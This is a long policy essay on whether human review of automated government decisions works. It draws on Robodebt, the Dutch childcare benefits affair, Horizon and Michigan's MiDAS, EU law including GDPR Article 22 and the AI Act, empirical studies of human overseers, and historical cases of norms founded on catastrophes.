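In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government plan, called Safari, to link official files through a single identity number for each person. The outcry led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), that law barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour, and it set a similar rule for administrative decisions. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive made the idea a general right, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept it.

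| Date | Text | The three scandals at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1978 | French data protection law | None of the systems existed |
| October 1995 | EU directive, Article 15 | Horizon was not yet in use |
| April 2016 | GDPR, Article 22 | The mass Robodebt letters had not started |
| May 2019 | OECD principles on AI, which mention "human determination" | Robodebt was still running and the Horizon case was in court |
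| February 2020 | European Commission white paper on AI, which lists human oversight | Courts had ruled in all three countries, but the Dutch cabinet was still in office |
| April 2021 | Commission proposal for the AI Act | The Dutch cabinet had resigned three months earlier |

The scandals therefore cannot have created the norm, and at most they strengthened it. Even the complaint about officials who merely sign what the computer produces predates the peak of all three. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement under Article 22 must be more than "a token review". They also read the article as a prohibition, which organizations would have to follow whether or not anyone complained.

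Britain and the Netherlands had the European rule throughout the period of harm, but it gave little protection because people made the contested decisions. Australia had no equivalent, although Robodebt came closest of the three to the automated decisions the rule describes. Even under the European rule, Robodebt would not have qualified for the exception for automation authorized by law, because no law authorized it.

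### Michigan's warning

Australia could have learned from a scandal in the United States. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits while working. Employers reported earnings by the quarter, but the state paid benefits by the week. MiDAS spread each quarter's earnings evenly over its 13 weeks and treated any mismatch as a sign of fraud. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job and properly claimed for the other eight would appear to have earned $500 every week. Robodebt's averaging made the same mistake over a longer period.

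The system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked, and recorded fraud if they didn't reply. Penalties could reach four times the disputed sum. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), a comparison of welfare scandals, reports 34,000 false accusations and repayment demands as high as $187,000. Evictions, divorces and homelessness followed.

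When the state reviewed the cases, it reversed about 93 per cent of the roughly 22,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone. It also reversed about 44 per cent of some 22,600 findings in which staff had some part, so the process made thousands of false accusations even when people were involved. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the two rates does not measure exactly what the staff contributed.

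Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and Michigan stopped the fully automated findings later that year. The Australian government was then piloting Robodebt, which it automated in 2016. Robodebt's designers may well not have heard of MiDAS, since it belonged to one American state and the results of the review became public only around the turn of 2017, when Robodebt letters were already going out. No international organization had taken up the case by then, and Finnemore and Sikkink's account suggests that warnings seldom spread between countries without one.

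### Similar scandals without an algorithm

A benefits scandal came to light in Norway in October 2019, in the same weeks as the Dutch and Australian court defeats. Bouwmeester reports that the welfare agency had for years refused benefits to people who spent time in other European countries, or reclaimed benefits from them. Norwegian law required recipients to stay in Norway, which breached European social security rules. The agency wrongly demanded repayment in at least 2,400 cases. At least 80 people were wrongly convicted of fraud, and some of them went to prison.

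Officials, prosecutors and judges handled the Norwegian cases and made the same mistake about the law, so the public there had no reason to respond by demanding more human authority over computers.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, compared Norway's scandal with the Dutch affair in a 2021 opinion. It also mentioned an Irish case, in which the state had unlawfully charged elderly people in residential care for nearly three decades. Neither the Norwegian nor the Irish case concerned an algorithm. The commission treated the Dutch affair as a failure of law and of the institutions that should have corrected it. Bouwmeester similarly argues that weak control by parliaments and courts helped each of these scandals to start and last. His remedy would be stronger checks on government, and letting caseworkers override a score would be only a small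 part of that.

### What campaigners and scholars used the cases for

Of the three, the Dutch affair seems to have had the most influence abroad. It involved a model that learned from data, unequal treatment by nationality and the fall of a government, and it broke while the EU was preparing a law on AI. Horizon largely concerned English rules of evidence, which matter less to legislators elsewhere in Europe.

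Many of the foreign references to the Dutch childcare benefits affair use it as an illustration. *Algorithmic Governance, the Dutch Childcare Allowance Scandal* (Blokker, 2026), published in an Italian legal journal, quotes two scholars who call it a "textbook example of failed algorithmic governance". The paper presents the affair as an application of SyRI, although SyRI was a separate system. *Mapping the discourse on evidence-based policy, artificial intelligence, and the ethical practice* (2023) uses the affair to try out a classification of arguments about AI in policy making. Such references show that educated people abroad know of the affair and associate it with algorithms, but they are not evidence that any government changed a rule because of it.

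In October 2021 Amnesty International published *Xenophobic Machines*, a report on the Dutch childcare benefits affair. The report touched on human authority by criticizing the lack of information given to caseworkers who reviewed high-risk claims. But Amnesty's main demands were that governments stop using nationality and ethnicity in risk scores and assess the effect of such systems on human rights before using them. Amnesty later criticized welfare algorithms in Serbia, Denmark, Sweden and France. It acted as a norm entrepreneur, but mainly for a norm against discriminatory profiling.

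Some of the influence came to the Netherlands from abroad. The court that struck down SyRI in February 2020 referred to a submission by Philip Alston, the Australian lawyer who was then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty. According to an OpenGlobalRights article by contributors to that submission, observers hailed the judgment as the first anywhere to halt a digital welfare system on human rights grounds. International campaigners were therefore working on the issue before the childcare affair reached its peak, and the affair gave them a better-known example.

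The Council of Europe had also taken up the subject early. Its 2018 study of algorithms and human rights, which Blokker cites, argued that organizations that automate decisions have a greater duty to give the people affected a way to challenge them.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the most important place to look for the scandals' influence because it is binding and goes further on human oversight than Article 22. Article 14 requires the makers of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system. Organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. High-risk systems include those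 that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

This duty requires that humans be able to override the system, but not that anyone examine each case or decide it personally. It would have helped the Dutch caseworkers, who did not know why the model had selected a claim, but it would not have softened the repayment rule they had to apply. The Act excludes purely rule-based software, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt or Horizon, and it might not cover Australia's home-care tool either.

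The Dutch resignation cannot explain Article 14, because the Commission was already working on human oversight before the government resigned. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission listed human oversight first among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The white paper of February 2020 gave the rejection of a social security application as an example of a decision that a human might need to validate before it took effect. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021.

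The affair may have influenced later changes to the proposal. In 2023 the European Parliament added a duty on public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, and a right for people to receive an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. Neither was in the Commission's text. Amnesty and other groups had campaigned for such assessments, and Dutch members of the European Parliament had raised the affair in Brussels. A change that follows a scandal and matches what its critics wanted is better evidence of influence than a mention in a journal, but it is not proof. The same groups had also been asking for impact assessments on other grounds, and none of the three scandals is named in the Act's 180 recitals, which set out the reasons for it. Even if the affair did prompt these additions, they strengthened scrutiny and disclosure, while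 the article on human oversight had earlier origins.

The duty does not yet apply. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of changes to its digital laws, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, explains that the institutions separated the AI Act changes from the rest because the deadline was so close. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that negotiators agreed a text on 6 May 2026 and that member states confirmed it a week later. The National Law Review reported in July that the change had entered into force and had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Benefit systems fall under the earlier date. The original Act had already given public authorities until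 August 2030 to bring systems in use into line.

The oversight duty is still law, and delaying it does not mean legislators rejected it. But they did not exempt benefit systems from the delay, which they would have had reason to do if they had considered it urgent to prevent a repeat of the Dutch affair.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

The same package contained a change to Article 22 of the GDPR. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission wanted to replace a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with a provision setting out when they are allowed. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticized this as a move away from a general ban. The proposal also widened the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, so that a company could rely on it even if a human could have made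 the decision. For example, under a strict reading of the present rule, a lender with enough staff to read every loan application would struggle to show that automatic refusals are necessary. Under the proposal, having the staff would not count against it.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted. The changes to Article 22 "appear to have been removed" from the Council's first draft, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* credits the removal to concerns raised by campaigners, academics and data protection authorities. A later Council draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, appears to restore the language of a right, though it may keep some of the looser test for contracts.

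The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). MEPs have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a website that scores MEPs on privacy. *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (The Paypers), which relies on the privacy group noyb, reports that most of the centre-right group has leaned towards looser rules, the centre-left has defended the existing ones, and the far right has increasingly opposed the package. Because so much was still unsettled in late October, Article 22 was almost certainly unchanged in December 2026.

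The resistance suggests that the older norm has defenders even when governments are eager to cut regulation. The resistance has less to do with the scandals, because the disputed exception matters mostly to companies such as lenders and employers. A benefits agency would normally rely on a separate exception for decisions that national law authorizes. Every version keeps that exception, so a member state could still automate its benefit decisions by passing a law with suitable safeguards.

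Britain, which had left the EU, did loosen its own version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's privacy regulator, by contrast, completed rules on automated decisions in 2025 that impose duties from January 2027, Rijo reports. The rules bind businesses, so a Californian benefits office would not have to follow them.

### How far this is from a cascade

Some right to object to or contest a fully automated decision exists in far more countries than the three scandals could explain. The 27 EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway all apply Article 22 of the GDPR, and Britain, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa, Kenya, China and South Korea have provisions in their own data protection laws. That makes 37 countries without a systematic search, while a third of all states would be about 65. Such counts need care because the rights vary. Brazil's law, for example,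 gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed, but in 2019 it dropped the requirement that a person do the review.

The figure also overstates how many governments chose the norm independently. Thirty of the 37 share a single regulation, and several of the others modelled their laws on European ones, which helps their companies exchange data with Europe. A UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI, which includes human oversight, has even wider support on paper, since all 193 member states adopted it in November 2021. It is not binding, and endorsing it required very little of them.

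Most of these countries give people a right to some form of human review. Few of the laws provide for the human override that Australian senators have demanded for home care. If the norm has come anywhere near a tipping point, it has done so in its weakest form, and mainly because of European data protection law.

It would be evidence that the scandals had helped to cause a cascade if a government with no scandal of its own gave officials power over automated results and cited Robodebt or the Dutch affair as its reason. Women's suffrage similarly reached countries where hardly anyone was campaigning for it. One such law on automated results, with the citation in its explanatory memorandum or the minister's speech, would be much stronger evidence than a large number of journal articles. Researchers could also date every national rule and check whether adoption sped up after 2020, allowing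 for countries that were copying the GDPR anyway. Criticism between governments would also count, because states that accept a norm criticize one another for breaking it. A government criticized in this way would have to explain to foreign ministers, as well as to its own voters, why no human could change an automated decision.

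## Whether human review would have prevented these failures

Other governments considering a rule that gives people authority over automated results have reason to ask whether it would have helped in the three cases that made the demand for it famous. Nobody can rerun the schemes, but the record shows what the officials knew, what the law allowed them to do and what their managers wanted. In the table, each form of human authority is added in turn while everything else stays the same.

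| | An official decides each case | An official can override the result before it takes effect | Someone reviews the decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Would have helped, mainly by slowing the scheme down | Little help: the official would have seen the same yearly total as the computer | Already existed: it freed people who appealed, and the scheme went on |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Already existed for selected claims, but officials had to apply the all-or-nothing rule | Some help: payments might have resumed sooner, but repayments would have been as harsh | Already existed, but judges upheld the rule until October 2019 |
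| Horizon | Already existed at every stage | Might have helped if the official had had the error logs | Already existed, but most convictions stood until 2021 or later |

In five of the nine combinations, the safeguard was there while the harm was going on.

### Robodebt: slow officials and successful appeals

Human decisions would have helped most in Australia, mainly because compliance officers worked far more slowly than the automated system. At their old pace of about 20,000 files a year, they would have needed more than 21 years to reach the 433,000 people who received unlawful debts. They would also have had time to ask for payslips.

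Managers could have undermined such a rule by having staff sign each debt while keeping the volume the same. With the same staff and 52 times as many cases, officers would have had less than nine minutes for a file that had once taken a working day, and if instructed to average income, they would have done so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of the law, economics and technology of the subject, describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high.

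Australian welfare law already had a clause that treats a computer's decision as an official's own. Section 6A of the social security administration act, which came from a 2001 bill on debt recovery, covers any decision that the head of the department can make under social security law. Jobberns and Guihot (2024), in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*, examined 35 Acts with powers of this kind and found that most had passed with little or no debate. An official advisory council had recommended in 2004 that computers make final decisions only where no discretion was involved. Section 6A did not make averaging lawful, but it shows how easily a statute can make an official legally responsible for a computer's decision.

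The appeals failed to stop the scheme for a different reason. Suppose the department demands A$4,000 from each of 1,000 people, and 20 of them appeal and win. The department loses A$80,000 but can still collect A$3.92 million. Even if every tribunal member decides correctly, the department has little financial reason to change its method.

A review can stop a practice only if someone must apply its result to similar cases. In *Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government*, a submission to the Australian government's consultation, Sacher and Santow (2025) recommended a legal duty to notify people when an error has affected an automated decision about them. They also wanted agencies to encourage staff to report patterns of complaints to senior officials. With these measures in place, a ruling like Terry Carney's in March 2017 might have affected more than one recipient.

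### The Netherlands and Horizon: power without information

The Dutch caseworkers had authority over each selected claim but did not know why the model had selected it. Enbergs and colleagues found that caseworkers also struggled to see who had registered, changed or acted on a risk signal, because several divisions of the tax authority could enter and update signals in one central database under different standards. An official with the power to override would have had to decide whether to trust a warning of unknown origin.

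Better information would have led some caseworkers to release payments, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have applied.

A human override could have worked at one point in the Horizon cases, when the system reported a shortfall that the subpostmaster had to cover. Someone with the power to suspend the debt and access to Fujitsu's error logs might have found the repeated delivery at Dalmellington before anyone asked for the money. But an ordinary Post Office manager saw only the same figure as the subpostmaster, and worked for the organization that wanted to be paid. Without the logs and some independence from the Post Office, a reviewer with the power to override would probably have changed very little.

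### How well people oversee machines

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) made an early and general case against relying on human overseers. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. They included the European limit on fully automated decisions, a Canadian requirement that a human make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and a Washington State law that allows some facial recognition if people meaningfully review high-impact decisions. Policy makers seldom cited evidence that such oversight works. Green concluded that the vast majority of the research suggested people could not reliably do what the policies asked of them.

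More recent studies give a less uniform picture. People sometimes accept bad advice, as automation bias would predict, and sometimes reject good advice.

Between May and July 2025, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organizations in Los Angeles 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American benefit for buying food (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49 per cent right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

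Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, scored 76.3 per cent. Caseworkers with the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, scored 57.1 per cent. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most people could answer unaided. On those questions, they cut accuracy by two-thirds compared with caseworkers who saw no suggestion. Caseworkers also ignored good advice, scoring only 65 per cent on the hardest questions even when every suggestion was correct.

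The caseworkers were advising applicants, not deciding claims, and they took the test without their usual files or colleagues. More than a third also failed an attention check. The researchers thought inattention was realistic for busy caseworkers, so they kept this group in the main analysis. Excluding it gave similar results.

A trial in American child protection offers the best evidence that oversight can work. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of social workers who meet each morning to decide which reported families an investigator should visit. For a random part of a sample of 4,681, the teams could consult or ignore a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would place a child in foster care within two years.

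Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. The teams did not simply follow the score. Judging by their notes, it seems to have saved them time searching through a family's history and helped them focus on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this rests on a simulation, because a trial without human decisions was neither legal nor practical.

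Several conditions that helped these teams were absent in the three scandals. The social workers understood what went into the score, had information that it did not include, discussed each family in a group of about five, and had not been told to produce savings.

A similar score had a much smaller effect in Douglas County, Colorado. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment, some with the score and some without. They identified only two cases in which a high score changed the team's decision. Teams noticed very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained disagreements with the algorithm by saying that it relied too heavily on the past. They were clearly not just approving the score, though the transcripts cannot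 show whether their decisions were right.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's advice. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A rule that gives every official the same power to override will therefore produce very different results from one official to the next.

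Human review may also fail to prevent discrimination, because the reviewer may share the system's bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some were advised by an AI system that used gender and nationality, some by one that did not, and some had no advice. Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them which they were using. In interviews afterwards, they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. Caseworkers at Toeslagen were in a similar position, because their employer wanted to catch fraud.

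### Why an override helps in some systems and harms in others

The bail findings seem to contradict the case for human authority in Robodebt, but both can be true because the two systems differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of a system's mistakes and wrongly reverse 10 per cent of its correct results. If the system makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases, reviewers leave 4 of them and add 9 of their own:

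10 × 0.4 + 90 × 0.1 = 13 mistakes

If it makes 60 mistakes in 100, the same reviewers more than halve the total:

60 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.1 = 28 mistakes

With these invented rates, review reduces mistakes only if the system is wrong in more than about one case in seven. Averaging was probably wrong far more often than that for people with uneven earnings. A mistake also harms an innocent person more than it harms the state, so a government may reasonably accept more mistakes in total if fewer of them fall on individuals.

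The benefit of human review depends heavily on how many mistakes the reviewers catch. An official who sees only the computer's figure catches almost none, however often the system is wrong, so the review adds little except delay and a formal approval.

### What makes a human intervention meaningful

In 2017, European data protection authorities rejected "a token review" and said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The caseworkers in the childcare affair had only part of that authority, because they could decide a claim but not soften the repayment rule. Australia's home-care assessors have none, because they cannot change a result.

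The Dutch data protection authority took this further in guidance issued in July 2025, which Digital Government describes as a way "to facilitate meaningful human intervention". The guidance covers reviewers' working conditions as well as their formal powers. A reviewer who is under time pressure, or whose screen makes agreement the easiest choice, may have full authority and never use it. The guidance creates no new duty, but the authority also enforces data protection law, so a Dutch agency that ignores it risks enforcement.

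*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents a more demanding test with two parts, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires that someone can follow that behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Robodebt fails on tracking, since a student's good reason for having no income in spring made no difference unless she supplied the payslips herself. It does better on tracing than one might expect, because the royal commission could name the officials who had understood the method and kept it, although this took a change of government.

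An outsider can check some of this from records. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six American systems, judges whether oversight is nominal by how often reviewers are known to reject the algorithm's recommendation. A rate near zero is ambiguous, because the system may be accurate. Agencies could find out by inserting cases they know to be wrong, as airports test their staff by projecting images of weapons into luggage scans. A substantial rejection rate can also mislead, because reviewers may be rejecting the wrong recommendations. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones.

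### When a score is itself the decision

Whether a human intervenes also depends on where the decision takes place. A German bank refused someone a loan based on a score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA declined to explain in full, arguing that it only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the recipient draws strongly on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain a calculation it had not made and the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made. *Better Together*, an article on fairness and oversight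 in the AI Act, credits this judgment and an earlier one on airline passenger data with establishing a link between fairness and human intervention.

The judgment weakens the common defence that a human always takes the final decision, because a court has to ask how much the human relied on the score.

The SCHUFA ruling might also apply to some risk selection. Toeslagen's caseworkers never saw the scores, so they could not have relied on them when judging claims. But the agency relied heavily on the scores to choose whom to check, and a check could put a payment on hold for months. If a court regarded this delay as a significant effect, it could treat the selection as an automated decision. However, SCHUFA concerned a refused loan, and a benefits agency could argue that it had not yet refused anything. It could also rely on a national law that authorized its method and protected the people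 affected.

### The objection that review gives false comfort

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems easier to adopt. Ministers can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the official who oversees it, and the agency and its supplier can blame that official when something goes wrong. The Australian health department did something similar when it answered complaints about home care by pointing to the information assessors had entered.

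Junior staff also have reason to agree with the machine. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. Albright argues that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation, because they can share the blame with it. In a benefits office looking for fraud, the same incentive would work against claimants. A caseworker who wrongly cleared a flagged parent would have ignored a warning, and so could expect more blame than one who followed procedure and pursued an innocent parent.

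Green proposes keeping human oversight but requiring an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would have to publish this justification and win public approval before it starts. Robodebt would have had trouble passing, because an honest account of averaging would have invited the objections that Peter Whiteford and the tribunal members later made. But the department hid the method from ministers in its Cabinet proposal, and it might have written a misleading justification too. The Dutch parliament had openly approved a benefits law without a hardship clause. Most of Horizon's harmful faults became apparent only in use, after any approval would have been given.

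Defenders of a human-review rule can reply that Green's evidence has little bearing on later appeals. He defines human oversight as judgement exercised when the algorithm produces its result, which covers the human decision and the override. An appeal tribunal hears the person affected, can look at payslips the computer never had, and does not answer to the managers who want the savings. In Australia, such a tribunal applied the law correctly while the department was misapplying it.

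The rule also gives people someone to hold to account. Deanna Amato's lawyers could take the government to court because the law treated her debt as a decision that an official had to defend. Part of the purpose of such a rule is to make officials expect that they will have to defend the next decision too. Whether it protects junior staff depends on whom the law names. Sacher and Santow want every law that lets a computer decide to state which human is ultimately responsible. They also want individuals protected from bearing the cost of an automated error, even when an official's use of the system contributed to it. If the law names whoever chose the method, blame goes to someone who can change it.

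This reply makes a stronger case for answerability and review than for having an official check each result. Michigan's experience also supports this distinction, since the state later reversed thousands of fraud findings that staff had been involved in.

### What a failed rule would do to the norm

The next scandal may well have a human in the loop, because many agencies now say they have one. Officials who dislike the norm of human authority could then argue that it had been tried and had not worked. The research offers them some support. In the Los Angeles experiment, caseworkers got about a quarter of the answers wrong even with chatbots that were right at least 96 per cent of the time, so a minister who cared only about correct answers would remove the caseworkers. As software improves, more studies are likely to find similar results.

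If supporters defend human authority on grounds of accuracy, each new result on accuracy could therefore weaken their case. Their case is more secure when they argue that a person should be able to put her case to someone who can change the outcome and must answer for it. Better software does not weaken that argument, although it may mean that outcomes need changing less often.

A norm can also survive a visible failure. People handled every suspect claim in the Dutch childcare affair, and the public responded by demanding more humanity from officials. The scandal may have changed officials too. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested whether people follow advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm rather than a human expert, or when it fits a stereotype. Members of the public followed advice more readily when it fit a stereotype,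 but a sample of 1,345 civil servants, tested shortly after the scandal, did not. Neither group followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits affair made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They had no comparable test from before the affair, so the difference may instead come from civil servants' training or habits. If they are right, the affair gave these officials the alertness that a rule on human review assumes reviewers already have, and the effect will last only as long as agencies teach this alertness to people who joined after 2021.

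## Earlier catastrophes that founded norms, and some that did not

A rule on human authority over automated decisions has to outlast the anger that produced it. Soldiers, drug companies and tanker owners still follow rules that began with a catastrophe decades or even generations ago, while other catastrophes, some of them worse, led to few lasting rules. Six well-known cases suggest what explains the difference and how the three scandals compare.

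### Six catastrophes

In June 1859 a French and Italian army defeated the Austrians at Solferino. History Today's *The Founding of the Red Cross Movement* gives estimates of 30,000 to 40,000 casualties, and there were too few doctors to treat the thousands of wounded men on the field. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who saw them, published a book in 1862 that called for a treaty on the care of the wounded and for volunteer societies to help army doctors. He and four others in Geneva formed the committee that became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In August 1864 delegates from a dozen countries adopted the first Geneva Convention, according to the ICRC. The treaty obliged armies to care for wounded soldiers of either side and gave medical services a common emblem. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the founders had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical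 staff and supplies as spoils of war. The committee then helped states teach the rules to their soldiers, collected reports of violations and publicized them.

The sedative thalidomide led to a new law in the United States within a year, although it was never on sale there. According to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it when the application reached Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She distrusted the company's safety data and kept asking for more. By late 1961 it was clear that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application, as Global Health NOW recounts. Thousands of babies around the world had hands or feet growing directly from the trunk. The FDA identified 17 cases in the United States, where the company had supplied tablets for about 20,000 patients in trials.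 In July 1962 Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive a drug bill that he later said had been losing momentum, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, and Congress passed the bill on 10 October. Since then manufacturers have had to show the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe.

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil. According to Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years. Seventeen months after the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made those who spill oil pay for cleaning it up and required new tankers to have double hulls. The Coast Guard, which already inspected ships, took on much of the enforcement. Birkland contrasts the spill with the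 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which did little visible harm, happened in a field already divided into two hostile camps, and had less concrete results.

The norm against using nuclear weapons has taken far longer to form, and scholars still dispute whether it is a norm. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of that year. In 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters he saw no reason not to use such weapons on military targets, as one would use a bullet. No state has used one in war since the bombing of Nagasaki three days after Hiroshima. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this restraint a taboo, while others attribute it to fear of retaliation. Survivors, scientists, peace movements and states without the weapons all promoted the norm, and no single organization took charge of it. In 1996 the International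 Court of Justice advised that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held in extreme cases of self-defence. A treaty banning them followed in 2017, 72 years after Hiroshima, but no state that possesses the weapons has joined it.

In Rwanda in 1994, extremists in the Hutu leadership organized the killing of hundreds of thousands of Tutsis, along with Hutu opponents. Two weeks after the killing began, the UN Security Council withdrew most of its peacekeepers from the country. Shame over this failure helped to produce the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government does not protect its people from mass atrocities. An international commission set out the idea in 2001, advocacy groups and UN officials promoted it, and a UN summit adopted it in 2005. By then, large-scale killing had been going on in Darfur,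 in western Sudan, for two years, and no outside force had stopped it. Ambrosetti (2010), in *Beyond the "Norm Entrepreneur" Model*, judges that the principle still had weak effects in practice.

American school shootings have attracted enormous attention but led to little national law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut. Four months later a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. In June 2022, after another gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest law that tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded mental health services. This was 23 years after the murders at Columbine High School made such shootings a national issue. Campaign groups founded by bereaved families had pressed for much more, but the gun lobby opposing them had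 been organizing for longer.

### What the lasting rules had in common

People respond strongly to bodily harm that follows directly from an act, but such harm is not enough to found a norm. The school shootings involved it as plainly as any event could, and no norm followed. Nor is such harm strictly necessary. The Exxon Valdez spill harmed wildlife and fishing towns, and the visible damage was enough to found a norm.

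The innocence of the victims may matter as much as their injury in determining whether a catastrophe founds a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking gained strength when people learned that second-hand smoke harmed bystanders. Nobody could blame a baby for the effects of thalidomide. In the three scandals, the harm was largely an accusation, so the public had to learn that the victims were innocent before it could be angry on their behalf. For many of the subpostmasters, this took about two decades.

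Finnemore and Sikkink also report the political scientist Richard Price's doubt that the horror of a harm explains the rule against it. Price argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than others that armies use freely. In his account, the ban lasted partly because people associated these weapons with poison, which states had already prohibited. If he is right, a new norm depends partly on an older rule that campaigners can attach it to. Automated debts have an advantage over most subjects here, because campaigners can appeal to the right to a hearing, which is very old.

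Outsiders can recognize a breach of a clear rule, such as an army leaving the enemy's wounded to die. The responsibility to protect does not settle who must act, when, or with how much force, so a state that does nothing can always claim that the moment has not come. "Human oversight" is similarly vague, since it can mean making a decision, overriding one or reviewing one.

A lasting organization can defend a rule after the public has lost interest. The ICRC usually learns of a violation after it has happened, and then relies on persuasion and publicity. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so the rule takes effect even when no one is watching for breaches. Ben Green proposed a similar approval for public algorithms, with evidence published before an agency starts to use one. No such organization can order a state to protect the people of another country.

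Two of the fastest responses used a solution that existed before the disaster, and such a solution can fit the disaster poorly. Before 1962 the FDA could already refuse a drug it thought unsafe, which is how Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market. Kefauver's bill had included controls on the price of medicines. Congress dropped the price controls, which manufacturers had most reason to fight, and kept the requirement that a drug should work. Thalidomide was an effective sedative and might have met that requirement. The demand for a human in the loop is a similarly poor fit for the Horizon prosecutions, in which humans made every contested decision. The thalidomide case suggests that a poorly fitting remedy can still establish a useful rule, although it leaves the original failure for others to fix.

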